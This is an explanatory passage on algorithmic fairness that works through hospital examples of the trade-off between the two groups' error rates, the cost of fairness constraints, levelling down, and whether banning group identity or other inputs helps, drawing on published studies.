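A negative change means that the switch helps the group. Δ_R(x) is never negative, because the starting rule is already the best one for Red. Δ_B(x) is negative where the two groups' best decisions differ and positive where they agree, unless Blue does equally well under both decisions. The ratio

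s(x) = Δ_B(x) / Δ_R(x)

is the change in Blue's error per point of error added to Red, and it is also the slope of the step that the switch produces in the feasible set. (If Red does equally well under both decisions at some value, the starting rule uses the one that is better for Blue, and that value goes last.)

Readers who compare this account with the May 2024 text of Liang and colleagues may notice two apparent mistakes in that text. One sentence treats an increase in error as a reason to choose a decision. The formula for rule i switches only i − 1 values, whereas the accompanying figure switches i.

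To trace the frontier, the designer switches the input values in order from the lowest ratio to the highest. The values with negative ratios come first, and switching each one lowers Blue's error and raises Red's. The earliest switches lower Blue's error most for each point of error they add to Red. After switching the last value with a negative ratio, the designer has reached Blue's best rule and traced the whole Pareto frontier. Mixing each rule with the next gives the points in between.

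If the inputs are balanced, the designer stops there. If they are skewed towards Red, the designer goes on to switch the decision for values where the same decision is best for both groups, again starting with the lowest ratio. Each of these switches raises both groups' error, and the earliest ones harm Blue least for each point of error they add to Red. The designer stops as soon as the gap closes, usually partway through a switch, so that only a random share of the people with that value get the new decision. If the gap never closes, the last useful switch is the last one with a ratio below 1, because a switch with a ratio above 1 would harm Blue more than Red and widen the gap.

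This order works because the decision at one value doesn't affect the errors at any other. A rule's errors are therefore those of the starting rule plus the steps for each value it switches. To get the lowest possible error for Blue at a given error for Red, a designer first takes the steps that reduce Blue's error most per point added to Red's. Geometrically, the feasible set is a sum of line segments, one for each input value, and laying these segments end to end in order of slope gives its lower boundary.

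Three yes-or-no inputs allow 256 rules, but the sequence of switches contains only nine, from no switches to eight. These nine rules and mixtures of neighbouring ones are enough to produce every point on the frontier.

### The frontiers of examples A and B

In examples A and B, each of the three values covers a third of the patients in each group, so a change in the error at one value changes the group's overall error by a third as much. At value 1 in example A, 90% of Red patients and 20% of Blue patients need treatment. Red's best rule treats everyone with this value. If the hospital stops treating them, the error among these Red patients rises from 10% to 90%, which adds 0.8/3 = 0.267 to Red's overall error. The error among these Blue patients falls from 80% to 20%, which subtracts 0.6/3 = 0.200 from Blue's overall error. The table lists the values in the order the hospital would switch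 them.

| Example and value | Switch | Change in Red's error | Change in Blue's error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, value 2 | Start treating | +0.133 | −0.267 | −2.00 |
| A, value 1 | Stop treating | +0.267 | −0.200 | −0.75 |
| A, value 3 | Start treating | +0.200 | +0.200 | 1.00 |
| B, value 3 | Start treating | +0.033 | −0.133 | −4.00 |
| B, value 1 | Stop treating | +0.300 | +0.067 | 0.22 |
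| B, value 2 | Start treating | +0.267 | +0.133 | 0.50 |

In example A, the frontier starts at the Red-optimal point, (0.200, 0.633). Switching value 2 leads to (0.333, 0.367), and switching value 1 leads to the Blue-optimal point, (0.600, 0.167). The frontier ends there because the inputs are balanced. Switching value 3 as well would lead to (0.800, 0.367), which adds 20 percentage points to both errors without changing the gap between them. The frontier crosses the 45-degree line on its second segment, at about (0.352, 0.352).

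In example B, the groups' best decisions differ only for value 3, so the Pareto frontier is a single segment. Switching the decision for that value moves the errors from (0.200, 0.467) to the Blue-optimal point, (0.233, 0.333). Red still has the lower error there, and the fairness-accuracy frontier continues by switching the decision for value 1. Switching it completely would lead to (0.533, 0.400), where Red has the higher error. The groups' errors become equal three sevenths of the way along this second segment, at (0.362, 0.362).

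At that point, the hospital treats everybody with value 3 and nobody with value 2. It also turns away three in seven of the patients with value 1, chosen at random, although 95% of the Red patients and 60% of the Blue patients with this value need treatment. The hospital switches its decision for these patients first because value 1 predicts need very well for Red patients and poorly for Blue ones. Switching therefore raises the error by 90 percentage points among the Red patients with this value and by only 20 among the Blue ones.

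The hospital could also close the gap by leaving value 1 alone and treating three quarters of the patients with value 2, most of whom don't need treatment. Both errors would then be 0.433 instead of 0.362, so the order of the switches matters a lot even when two policies achieve the same equality. Still, under the best rule for achieving equality, the hospital knowingly withholds treatment from people who probably need it. It might find the policy much harder to defend when described this way than as a drop in accuracy.

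### Weights on the errors and the gap

The weighted sum that traces out the frontier is

γ_R·r + γ_B·b + γ_F·|r − b|,

where γ_R and γ_B are positive and γ_F is zero or more. Designers who minimise it choose only points on the frontier. If another feasible point dominated their choice, none of the three terms would be higher at that point, and at least one error would be lower, so the sum would be lower too.

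The converse, that every point on the frontier minimises some such sum, is easy to show for the Pareto frontier. On a segment where Blue's error falls k times as fast as Red's rises, a designer can give Red's error a weight of k, Blue's a weight of 1 and the gap a weight of 0. The weighted sum is then constant along the segment and no lower anywhere else in the feasible set.

When inputs are balanced, the whole frontier is the Pareto frontier, so a designer's choice can be explained without putting any weight on the gap. In example A, an egalitarian chooses (0.352, 0.352). A designer who ignores the gap and counts an error in Red as three quarters as bad as one in Blue could also choose this point, though every other point on its segment of the frontier would do equally well by that standard. With balanced inputs, an observer therefore couldn't tell from a single choice whether a designer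 cared about equality itself or only about one group more than the other.

With skewed inputs, no positive weights on the errors alone lead to the stretch beyond the Pareto frontier. Where Blue has the higher error, the gap is b − r, and the weighted sum becomes

(γ_R − γ_F)·r + (γ_B + γ_F)·b.

When the weight on the gap exceeds the weight on Red's error, the first coefficient is negative, and the designer counts an increase in Red's error as an improvement in itself. On a segment with slope s, the sum stays constant if

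γ_F = (γ_R + s·γ_B) / (1 − s).

Every point on the segment then minimises the sum. By convexity, the sum with b − r in place of the gap is also lowest on the segment. The true gap, |r − b|, is never smaller than b − r, so no point below the 45-degree line can do better.

If both errors have a weight of 1, the formula simplifies to (1 + s)/(1 − s). The designer prefers the far end of the segment if the weight on the gap is above this number, and the near end if it is below. In example B, the slope s is 2/9 on the stretch beyond the Pareto frontier, so the designer accepts more errors for both groups only if the weight on the gap is above 11/7, or about 1.57. In example A, s is −0.75 on the segment that crosses the 45-degree line, so the designer chooses equal errors at any weight above 1/7, or about 0.14.

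The formula also shows where a Rawlsian designer, who minimises the larger of the two errors, stops. The larger error equals (r + b + |r − b|)/2, so minimising it gives the gap the same weight as each error. The formula gives this relative weight of 1 when s is zero, which is where the boundary turns from falling to rising. With skewed inputs, the Rawlsian therefore stops at the optimal point of the group with the higher error. A designer who weighs both errors equally will go further along a rising boundary only if they give the gap more weight than a Rawlsian does.

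An egalitarian would accept any increase in errors for the slightest reduction in the gap, so no fixed weights can reproduce an egalitarian's ranking of all possible pairs of errors. But once the inputs are given and have finitely many values, a large enough weight on the gap leads to the choice an egalitarian would make. In example B, any weight above 1.57 is large enough.

The choices of designers who cap the gap are harder to reproduce with a weighted sum. If the hospital in example B allows a gap of at most five percentage points, its best choice lies in the middle of the last segment, at about (0.298, 0.348). A designer who weights the errors equally skips this point, moving from (0.233, 0.333) to (0.362, 0.362) as the weight on the gap rises above 1.57. At exactly 1.57, the designer is indifferent between all the points on the segment. Software that minimises a weighted sum may therefore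 never return the point that a cap would select.

These jumps occur because the frontier has straight segments. Liu and Molinari study inputs with a sufficiently smooth distribution, such as finely measured blood pressure. They describe the feasible set by its support function, which gives the largest weighted sum of the two errors that any algorithm can produce for each pair of weights, positive or negative. With smooth inputs, each pair of weights has exactly one point in the feasible set that achieves this maximum. The frontier therefore curves without straight segments, and every point on it is the only best choice for some pair of weights.

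## What does a fairness constraint cost, and who pays?

A cap on the gap between two groups' errors usually reduces accuracy. Suppose the groups are equally large and the hospital chooses the rule with the lowest average error among those that satisfy the cap. The loss in accuracy is that rule's average error minus the lowest average error possible without a cap.

In example A, a hospital with no cap chooses error rates of 0.333 for Red and 0.367 for Blue, an average of 0.350. Requiring exact equality moves both rates to 0.352. Red's error rate rises by 1.9 percentage points and Blue's falls by 1.4, so the average rises by only 0.2 points. Among 10,000 patients, the hospital makes 95 more mistakes about Red patients and 71 fewer about Blue ones.

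In example B, the hospital's error rates start at 0.233 for Red and 0.333 for Blue, an average of 0.283. Making the rates exactly equal raises both to 0.362. Closing the 10-point gap adds 12.9 percentage points to Red's error rate and 2.9 to Blue's. Among 10,000 patients, the hospital makes 643 more mistakes about Red patients and 143 more about Blue ones.

Looser caps on the gap raise average error less. A cap of 3.3 points or more in example A, or 10 points or more in example B, doesn't raise it at all, because the gap is already that small. A five-point cap in example B raises average error by 3.9 points, half as much as requiring equality does.

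### Why the price varies

On a straight stretch of the frontier, the price is the number of points by which the hospital has to close the gap, multiplied by the cost of closing it by one point. That cost depends on the frontier's slope, s. If Blue has the higher error, closing the gap by one point changes

- Red's error by 1/(1 − s) points,
- Blue's error by s/(1 − s) points, and
- the average error by (1 + s)/(2(1 − s)) points.

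Red, the group with the lower error, always pays. Blue gains where the slope is negative and pays too where it is positive, which can happen only with skewed inputs. (If the hospital can use group identity, the slope is zero and Red pays alone.)

Narrowing the gap by one point raises average error by 1/14 of a point in example A, where the slope is −0.75, and by 11/14 of a point in example B, where it is 2/9. When the groups are the same size, the increase is less than half a point where Blue gains and more than half a point where Blue loses. It grows without bound as the slope approaches 1.

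Even so, equalising the errors can raise the average error substantially when the inputs are balanced. In a new example, C, half of the patients in each group have a shadow on a scan. All the Red patients with a shadow need treatment, as do 40% of the Blue patients with one, and nobody without a shadow does. The best rule for Red treats everyone with a shadow, which gives an error of 0 for Red and 0.30 for Blue. The best rule for Blue treats nobody, which gives 0.50 for Red and 0.20 for Blue. Each group has a lower error than the other under its own best rule, so the inputs are balanced. A hospital with no cap would choose Red's best rule, which has an average error of 0.15. To equalise the errors, it would have to turn away half of the patients with a shadow at random, and both errors would then be 0.25.

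| Example | Inputs | Gap closed | Red's error | Blue's error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Balanced | 3.3 points | +1.9 | −1.4 | +0.2 |
| B | Skewed towards Red | 10 points | +12.9 | +2.9 | +7.9 |
| C | Balanced | 30 points | +25 | −5 | +10 |

Equality reduces overall accuracy more in example C than in example B, even though Blue gains from it. Red loses five correct decisions for each one Blue gains, and the gap is three times as wide as in B. Balance therefore determines whether both groups can lose accuracy, but the size of the total loss depends on the slope and the gap.

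Skewed inputs can also allow equal error rates with little loss of accuracy. If the gap in example B had been one point instead of ten, closing it at the same slope would have raised average error by 0.8 points. At the other extreme, Liang and colleagues describe a signal that is always right about Red and right 60% of the time about Blue. The two groups' error rates are equal only if the designer ignores the signal, which raises the rates from 0% for Red and 40% for Blue to 50% for both, and the average error by 30 points.

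The groups' sizes also matter, because they determine which rule a hospital would use without a cap. If only a tenth of the patients in example B were Blue, the hospital would start with Red's best rule, which gives errors of 0.200 for Red and 0.467 for Blue. A ten-point cap would then lower Blue's error by 13.3 points and raise Red's by 3.3. A stricter cap would lower Blue's error by less, but even a cap requiring exact equality would lower it by 10.5 points. So when the inputs are skewed, a constraint doesn't necessarily leave both groups worse off.

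### Earlier work on the cost of fairness

Researchers were measuring the losses from fairness constraints several years before anyone defined group balance. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) studied decisions about which defendants to detain before trial. They used records of 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, and trained a model to predict who would be arrested for a violent crime within two years. Under each of three fairness constraints, they looked for the rule that prevented the most violent crime while detaining 30% of defendants.

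| Constraint | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees who are low-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 9% | 17% |
| Equal detention rates among those who would not commit a violent crime | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates among those with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

A "low-risk" person here is one whom the safest unconstrained rule would have released. That rule detains everyone whose estimated risk is above a single threshold. In Broward County it would have detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants, because the model gave more Black defendants high risk scores. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that if detention rates must be equal across races, the best rule uses a separate threshold for each race. If the total number of detainees is fixed, then for every low-risk person the court detains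 under such a rule, it releases a higher-risk person. The constraint therefore harms the low-risk people who are detained and the victims of the additional crimes.

These percentages aren't comparable with the figures in examples A to C because they are relative increases in crime, and the constraints apply to detention rates instead of overall error rates. They are also totals, so they don't show how the increase is split between Black and white residents.

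Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, described the trade-off as a curve showing the smallest loss of accuracy that any rule can achieve at each required level of fairness. The loss is zero up to the level of fairness that the most accurate rule already provides, and it never falls as the requirement rises further. For the main measures they studied, the curve is also convex, so each equal increase in required fairness adds at least as much loss as the one before.

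They also found what the height of the curve depends on. Write η(x) for the chance that a person with inputs x has the outcome in question, c for the threshold above which the most accurate rule says yes, and q(x) for the share of people with inputs x whose decision the constraint changes. The loss of accuracy is the average of

|η(x) − c| · q(x)

over the whole population. Changing a decision costs little if it was nearly a toss-up and a lot if it was clear-cut.

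This explains the difference between examples A and B. In both, the hospital equalises errors by turning away some patients with value 1. In example A, 55% of all patients with this value need treatment, so across the whole population, treating them is right only slightly more often than turning them away, even though the decision is clear-cut within each group. In example B, 77.5% of them need treatment. The hospital also turns away a much larger share of them in example B, three in seven compared with one in 14.

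Menon and Williamson measured fairness by comparing how often each group gets a positive decision, either overall or among people who have the outcome. They found that the accuracy lost to a fairness constraint depends on how well the inputs that predict the outcome also predict group membership. When they predict both well, even a mild constraint changes many clear-cut decisions.

According to *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024), other researchers later derived explicit formulas for the best rules under two fairness constraints. In 2019 they did so for equal rates of positive decisions, and in 2021 for equal rates of positive decisions among people who have the outcome. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) studies the Pareto frontier between a decision maker's goal and fairness for yes-or-no decisions.

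All of this work measures performance with a single number, so a cost curve would rise in each of examples A, B and C. The curve would not show that Blue gains in example C and loses in example B. That difference is visible only when the two groups' errors are plotted on separate axes.

### Does a trade-off exist at all?

Some scholars deny that fairness generally reduces accuracy. In a draft paper, *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, the Oxford law professor Cofone (2025) criticises companies, agencies and academics for treating the trade-off as a fact about all models. Cofone's examples include a 2023 programme call from DARPA, the US military's research agency, which described trade-offs between accuracy and fairness as "well-studied".

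The best rule that satisfies a fairness constraint can't be more accurate than the best rule overall, because the unconstrained search includes every rule in the constrained one. This holds only if both searches use the same inputs, labels and measure of accuracy, and if the unconstrained search finds the best rule. If a fairer model is also more accurate without any new inputs, then the labels or the measure of accuracy differed, or the unconstrained search didn't find the best rule.

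The old model may have been off the frontier, like a coin toss in example A. Evidence from real data shows that deployed algorithms can be off the frontier too. Cofone relies partly on a related finding, called model multiplicity, that developers can usually build many models with about the same accuracy but different effects on different groups. The draft also cites a 2021 article by Rodolfa and colleagues reporting negligible trade-offs in machine learning for public policy.

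The frontier determines how much fairness can improve for a small loss of accuracy. Suppose the hospital treats two models as equally accurate if their average errors are within one percentage point of each other. In example A, this tolerance is more than enough to allow exact equality. In example B, it allows the gap to shrink only from 10 points to about 8.7. Multiplicity is therefore a good reason to search for fairer models, but developers may not find one that is fair enough.

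Biased labels can also make a gain in accuracy look like a loss. Suppose 60% of Blue patients with a certain test result need treatment, but doctors have recorded only half of these cases, so the rate in the data is 30%. Treating all of these patients instead of none would then appear to raise the error rate among them from 30% to 70%, when it actually lowers the rate from 60% to 40%.

Cofone's central argument is that courts want to know who will commit another crime, but the data record who was arrested again. The draft cites one estimate that police are more than twice as likely to arrest Black suspects as white ones, and others that put the gap at between 9% and 22%. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2025) apply the argument to COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use. They conclude that fairness constraints can correct distortions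 in rearrest data and don't necessarily make predictions of reoffending less accurate. The same concern applies to the estimates for Broward County, which also rely on arrests.

The argument gives strong reason to distrust a measured loss of accuracy when the labels are poor, but it doesn't show that the true loss is zero. A constraint may also push decisions in the wrong direction. In the example with missing diagnoses, treating the Blue patients appears to raise Blue's error, so a cap on the recorded gap could discourage the hospital from treating them. Biased labels distort the whole feasible set, and therefore the test for whether the inputs are balanced.

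Finally, the measure of accuracy may have changed. In the first hospital example, if a tenth of patients are Blue, moving from rule A to rule B raises the average error over all patients but lowers the average error when the two groups are weighted equally. A report could therefore describe the same decisions as a loss or a gain in accuracy, depending on which average it used.

A change in how fairness is measured can have a similar effect. For the calibrated models in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, three kinds of unfairness in yes-or-no predictions add up to the model's mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how unevenly the outcome falls across the groups, so more accurate predictions always shrink the total. In experiments on COMPAS data, methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another, and the total grew. But unfairness towards one group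 cancels out unfairness towards the other in the total, so the total can be small while both are large. A designer who cares about one gap can still face a trade-off.

Cofone also argues that fairness can't conflict with accuracy when the definition of fairness refers to accuracy, as equal error rates do. Example B is a counterexample, because equal error rates there require worse predictions for both groups.

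The draft is right that no general law determines how much a fairness constraint reduces accuracy, and the reduction can be close to zero, as in example A. But calling the trade-off a "myth" is too strong, because some loss of accuracy can remain even with perfect labels and the best possible model. The draft itself proposes a test for when the trade-off may occur.

### Making both groups worse off

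The move to equality in example B is a case of levelling down. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) traces the standard objection back to the philosophers Derek Parfit and Roger Crisp. If a change lowers the better-off group to the level of the worse-off group and helps nobody, it is hard to say for whom the smaller inequality is an improvement. In example B, the constraint leads to more mistakes even for the group it is supposed to help.

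An egalitarian can reply that a change may be better in one respect without being better overall. The smaller gap in example B counts in favour of the change, and the additional mistakes count against it. A designer who takes this view gives the gap a limited weight and accepts the change only if that weight is high enough. Another reply is that equal error rates have effects that the rates don't measure. Patients may trust a hospital more if it serves both groups equally well, and Red patients have a stronger reason to demand better tests if they share the consequences of bad ones. These are claims about how people behave, and they may be false in a particular hospital.

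The theorem shows that with balanced inputs, both sides can reject any policy that raises both groups' errors, because another rule is better by both sides' standards. With skewed inputs, such a rule may not exist, and then the two sides have a moral disagreement that the theorem can't settle.

The leveling-down objection is also about people's wellbeing, and a higher error rate doesn't always make a group worse off. People may welcome the mistake when a bank wrongly approves their loan or a court wrongly releases them. To find out whether a constraint levels down, a designer has to choose a loss function that measures harm to the people affected.

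*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* suggests combining equality with a baseline for each group, so that the better-off group can't be levelled down. This blocks too much if the baseline is what each group gets from the most accurate rule. A strict baseline would forbid not only the levelling down in example B but also the equality in example A, which is an ordinary transfer between groups.

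A Rawlsian constraint is less restrictive, and a Rawlsian designer still stops short of making both groups worse off. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) finds a similar contrast in a model of acceptance decisions. When a Rawlsian decision maker gives fairness more weight, neither group's acceptance rate falls, whereas an egalitarian one may accept fewer people from the advantaged group.

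*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, a 2026 paper, studies two groups of people who decide whether to comply with a rule and whose costs of complying differ by group. Giving both groups the same incentives can raise compliance in a disadvantaged group or lower it in an advantaged one, depending on how those costs are distributed.

A recent experiment found levelling down in a system that millions of people use. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta, the owner of Facebook, must make the audience for each housing advert resemble the group of users eligible to see it. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran 36 pairs of identical adverts, with Meta's fairness system on for only one advert in each pair. In all 18 tests for race, the system reduced the imbalance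 from above 10% to below 10%. But adverts with the system on reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12.02% more.

The researchers looked more closely at six pairs of adverts for a hair product, which they expected Meta to show mostly to Black women. In four pairs, both groups they compared saw the advert less often when the fairness system was on. Six pairs is a small sample, and the two adverts in a pair went to separate audiences, so competition from other advertisers may explain some of the difference. Still, this levelling down was probably avoidable. When Imana and colleagues divided an advert's budget between groups instead, they reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost.

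In other cases, someone outside the two groups can pay by funding a larger budget. *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* (2026) compares ways of choosing environmental policies that benefit richer and poorer areas. The fair policy reduced the disparity but gave low-poverty areas less than the policy with the greatest total benefit would have. Guaranteeing those areas what they would have received from that policy on a 20% budget required a budget of at least 30%, and it left a larger disparity than the fair policy did without the guarantee.

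## Should group identity, or any other input, be banned?

In examples A and B, the hospital makes the same decision for Red and Blue patients with the same input value, because it can't use group identity. If it could, it would apply Red's best rule to Red patients and Blue's best rule to Blue ones. Laws often forbid this. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, bars lenders from basing decisions on an applicant's race or sex. Other bans cover inputs related to group membership, such as criminal records in hiring. The effect of a ban depends in particular on whether the person who chooses the algorithm cares about the gap between the groups' errors.

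### When the designer chooses the algorithm

If a designer may use group identity, decisions about one group's patients don't affect the other group's error. Any feasible error for Red can then be paired with any feasible error for Blue, so the feasible set is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. In example A, Red's error can range from 0.200 to 0.800 and Blue's from 0.167 to 0.833. Both groups' optimal points are at the bottom left corner, (0.200, 0.167), where each group has its lowest possible error.

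From this corner, the designer can narrow the gap only by making worse decisions for the group with the lower error. Liang and colleagues show that the fairness-accuracy frontier is a straight line from the corner to the fairness-optimal point, along which the group with the higher error keeps its lowest possible error.

| Example | Frontier without group identity | Frontier with group identity |
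|---|---|---|
| A | (0.200, 0.633) to (0.333, 0.367) to (0.600, 0.167) | (0.200, 0.167) to (0.200, 0.200) |
| B | (0.200, 0.467) to (0.233, 0.333) to (0.362, 0.362) | (0.200, 0.333) to (0.333, 0.333) |

Fairness now means raising the error for the group that is easier to predict, which is Blue in example A and Red in example B, and it leaves the other group's error unchanged. To equalise the errors in example B, the hospital would have to reverse the best decision for two in nine Red patients, chosen at random, while Blue's error stayed at 0.333.

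Even so, both utilitarians and egalitarians do better with group identity than without it. If the groups are the same size, the lowest average error falls from 0.350 to 0.183 in example A and from 0.283 to 0.267 in example B. The lowest equal error falls from 0.352 to 0.200 in example A and from 0.362 to 0.333 in example B.

Adding group identity usually makes the inputs skewed, even if they were balanced before, as in example A. But a designer who controls the algorithm can't be worse off for having group identity, because they can always ignore it and use one of the old algorithms. Menon and Williamson and several others had already pointed this out. A designer can use the balance or skew of the inputs to work out which trade-offs remain, but not to judge whether one set of inputs is better than another.

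A group can lose from the extra information even though no designer does. Suppose a designer in example B gives each group's error a weight of 1 and the gap a weight of 1.2. Without group identity, this designer stops at the Blue-optimal point, (0.233, 0.333), because narrowing the gap further would raise both groups' errors, which is worthwhile only if the gap's weight is above 1.57. With group identity, the frontier is flat, so closing the gap raises only Red's error, and a weight above 1 is enough. The designer now chooses (0.333, 0.333), which raises Red's error by ten percentage points and leaves Blue's unchanged.

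### When somebody else chooses the algorithm

The person who worries about fairness often doesn't choose the algorithm. A hospital may want as many correct diagnoses as possible, while a policymaker also wants diagnoses to be about equally accurate for different groups. The policymaker may not be able to dictate the algorithm but may be able to restrict its input data.

Liang and colleagues call any such restriction a garbling. It can remove an input, merge some of its values or add random noise. They cite a report by Chan and Eyster that administrators at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to influence law school admissions in 1997 by grouping applicants' entrance test scores into intervals and giving the admissions committee only the intervals. "Ban-the-box" laws, which stop employers from using criminal histories in hiring decisions, remove an input. The US Census Bureau adds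 noise to its data to protect privacy.

In the model, the designer chooses the garbling, and an agent, such as the hospital, then chooses the algorithm. The agent minimises

α_R·r + α_B·b,

where the weights α_R and α_B are positive and the designer knows them. A utilitarian agent weights each group by its size. A bank might give extra weight to a richer group because its loans are larger.

The agent can always ignore the data and make the same decision for everyone. Write e₀ for the weighted sum that results from treating everybody or from treating nobody, whichever is lower. No garbling can leave the agent with a sum above e₀. Liang and colleagues prove that this is the only limit on the designer's power. A designer who controls only the inputs can bring about any feasible pair of errors that satisfies

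α_R·r + α_B·b ≤ e₀.

The proof uses an extreme kind of garbling. The designer picks the rule that produces the desired errors, hides all the inputs, and sends the hospital a single message about each patient, "treat" or "don't treat". The hospital will follow the "treat" messages if treating the patients marked "treat" does no more harm than leaving them untreated. The other patients go untreated in both cases, so this condition holds when following every message is at least as good as treating nobody. Likewise, the hospital will follow the "don't treat" messages if following every message is at least as good as treating everybody. The hospital therefore follows both messages exactly when the designer's rule is at least as good for it as having no information.

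In example B with equally large groups, a designer can use this method to make a utilitarian hospital equalise the two errors at 0.362. Without information, the hospital does best by treating everybody, which gives an average error of 0.483, so the condition holds. The designer sends "treat" for everybody with value 3 and for four in seven patients with value 1, and "don't treat" for the rest. If the hospital could recognise the patients with value 1, it would treat them all, since 77.5% of them need treatment. But among the patients with a "don't treat" message, it can't tell those with value 1 from those with value 2, and only 37% of all the patients with that message need treatment, so it treats none of them.

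To find out whether input control can deliver the whole frontier, a designer needs to check only two points against the condition:

- the Red-optimal and Blue-optimal points if the inputs are balanced, or
- the Red-optimal and fairness-optimal points if they are skewed towards Red.

If these two points satisfy the condition, so does every point between them on the frontier. With balanced inputs, the frontier lies inside a triangle whose corners are the two optimal points and the point that combines both groups' lowest errors. The agent likes that third corner at least as much as the other two, so it prefers every point in the triangle to having no information. With skewed inputs, neither error falls along the stretch from the Pareto frontier to the fairness-optimal point, so the agent likes the fairness-optimal point least on that stretch.

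Example A passes this test if the groups are equally large, because treating nobody gives an average error of 0.450, compared with 0.417 at the Red-optimal point and 0.383 at the Blue-optimal point. But if more than four sevenths of the patients were Blue, a utilitarian hospital would rather treat nobody than follow the rule that is best for Red. A designer who cared almost exclusively about Red would then need to control the algorithm itself. With skewed inputs, the most egalitarian designers may be the ones who can't get what they want, as Liang and colleagues find in one of their two hospital data sets.

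### An input that is worth banning

In one example, a designer does best by banning an input completely. The input is the signal that is always right about Red and right 60% of the time about Blue. Suppose this signal is a medical test and is the hospital's only input. Red and Blue are equally large, and half of each group needs treatment. The hospital is utilitarian, and the designer is an egalitarian who controls only the inputs.

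The designer can pass on the test results with any amount of noise. Let k be the chance of a "treat" message after a positive test minus the chance of one after a negative test. It runs from 0, when the message carries no information, to 1, when the hospital in effect sees the result. The errors are

r = 0.5 − 0.5k and b = 0.5 − 0.1k,

so the gap between them is 0.4k. Better information helps both groups, but it helps Red five times as much. An egalitarian therefore chooses k = 0, which amounts to banning the test, and both groups end up with an error of 0.5.

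Less extreme designers may also prefer the ban. The frontier runs from (0, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.5) with a slope of 0.2. A designer who gives each error a weight of 1 prefers the ban if they give the gap a weight above 1.5, and prefers to pass on the results unaltered if that weight is below 1.5.

The case for a ban disappears if the designer can use group identity in the garbling. The designer then passes on Blue patients' results unchanged and reverses the results of 40% of Red patients, chosen at random. The message is right for 60% of each group. This is better than guessing, so the hospital follows it, and the errors are (0.4, 0.4). Both errors are ten percentage points lower than under a ban, and there is still no gap between them.

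Group identity is useful here because it lets the designer handle the test differently for the two groups. It doesn't predict who needs treatment, since half of each group does. Only the designer uses it, so the hospital never needs to see anybody's group.

### Does banning group identity hurt everyone?

Liang and colleagues prove that when designers can garble the inputs freely, excluding group identity makes every designer strictly worse off if and only if the other inputs are strictly balanced. Strictly worse off means that for any outcome a designer would choose under the ban, some outcome available without the ban has no higher error for either group and no larger gap between the groups' errors, and improves on at least one of the three.

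The equivalence requires that the agent like both group-optimal points under the ban at least as much as having no information. Otherwise, strict balance still guarantees that the ban hurts everyone, but a ban might also hurt everyone when the inputs are skewed. This requirement doesn't matter when the designer controls the algorithm directly.

The proof works because adding group identity to the inputs doesn't change either group's lowest possible error. A designer looking for the best rule for Red patients considers only those patients, so knowing that they are Red adds no information. But adding group identity does allow both groups to have their lowest errors at the same time.

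In example A, the lowest possible error is 0.200 for Red and 0.167 for Blue. If the algorithm can use group identity, Red's error is 0.200 at every point on the frontier, and Blue's is at most 0.200. If group identity is banned, Red's error is 0.200 only at Red's optimal point, where Blue's error is 0.633. The two frontiers therefore have no point in common. Every outcome that is possible under the ban remains possible when it is lifted, so the designer can then improve on every point of the frontier under the ban. An egalitarian designer, for instance, can reduce both groups' errors from 0.352 to 0.200. Strict balance guarantees in general that the frontiers are separate. With group identity, the group that is harder to predict has its lowest possible error everywhere on the frontier, and the other group's error is no higher than that. Under the ban, the harder-to-predict group has its lowest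 possible error only at its own optimal point, where strict balance implies that the other group's error is higher than its own.

The argument does not hold in example B. Red still has the lower error at the Blue-optimal point, (0.233, 0.333), and this point lies on the new frontier, which runs from (0.200, 0.333) to (0.333, 0.333). A designer who wants the lowest average error with a gap of at most ten percentage points chooses (0.233, 0.333) with or without the ban, and so loses nothing from it. This exception is narrow, since the utilitarian and the egalitarian both do worse under the ban. Nobody does better, because a designer with access to group identity can always leave it out of the garbling.

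The ban also harms no one if both groups' optimal points are the same point on the 45-degree line. In that case, the inputs are balanced, but not strictly, and one algorithm already gives both groups their lowest errors.

The result depends on where two points lie, so researchers can test it on data. Liu and Molinari developed a statistical test of whether excluding group identity is optimal and applied their methods to algorithms used in hospital care.

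### Banning other inputs

The second result on bans is that, when designers can use group identity, excluding any other decision-relevant input, such as a test score, makes every designer strictly worse off. An input is decision-relevant if each group includes people who look the same on the remaining inputs but for whom the best decision depends on the excluded one. If a university already knows applicants' school grades, a test score is decision-relevant if it would reverse at least one decision in each group.

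The condition is weak, and the result doesn't require balance. A decision-relevant input reduces the lowest possible error for both groups. When group identity is available, the group that is harder to predict has its lowest possible error at every point on the frontier, so reducing that error moves the whole frontier. In example B, a new test that reduced Blue's lowest error from 0.333 to 0.300 would make every designer better off, even if it were useless for Red. A test that helped only Red would extend the frontier to the left, but it wouldn't help an egalitarian, who would still choose (0.333, 0.333).

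Another made-up example shows how much this result depends on group identity. The two groups are equally large, 60% of each needs treatment, and half of each has visited a doctor often. Frequent visits are a sign of illness among Red patients, but among Blue patients, the people who rarely visit are the ones with untreated problems.

| Share needing treatment | Many visits | Few visits |
|---|---|---|
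| Red | 90% | 30% |
| Blue | 25% | 95% |

Visits are a decision-relevant input because each group's best rule depends on them. They are also strictly balanced, since the optimal points are (0.200, 0.850) for Red and (0.800, 0.150) for Blue. But if the hospital can't use group identity, utilitarian, Rawlsian and egalitarian designers would all choose to treat everybody, which gives errors of (0.400, 0.400). They would make the same choice if nobody had recorded visits, so banning that input would leave none of them worse off.

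Group identity is just as useless on its own, because the two groups have the same need for treatment. With both pieces of information, the hospital can reduce the errors to (0.200, 0.150), or to (0.200, 0.200) if it wants them equal.

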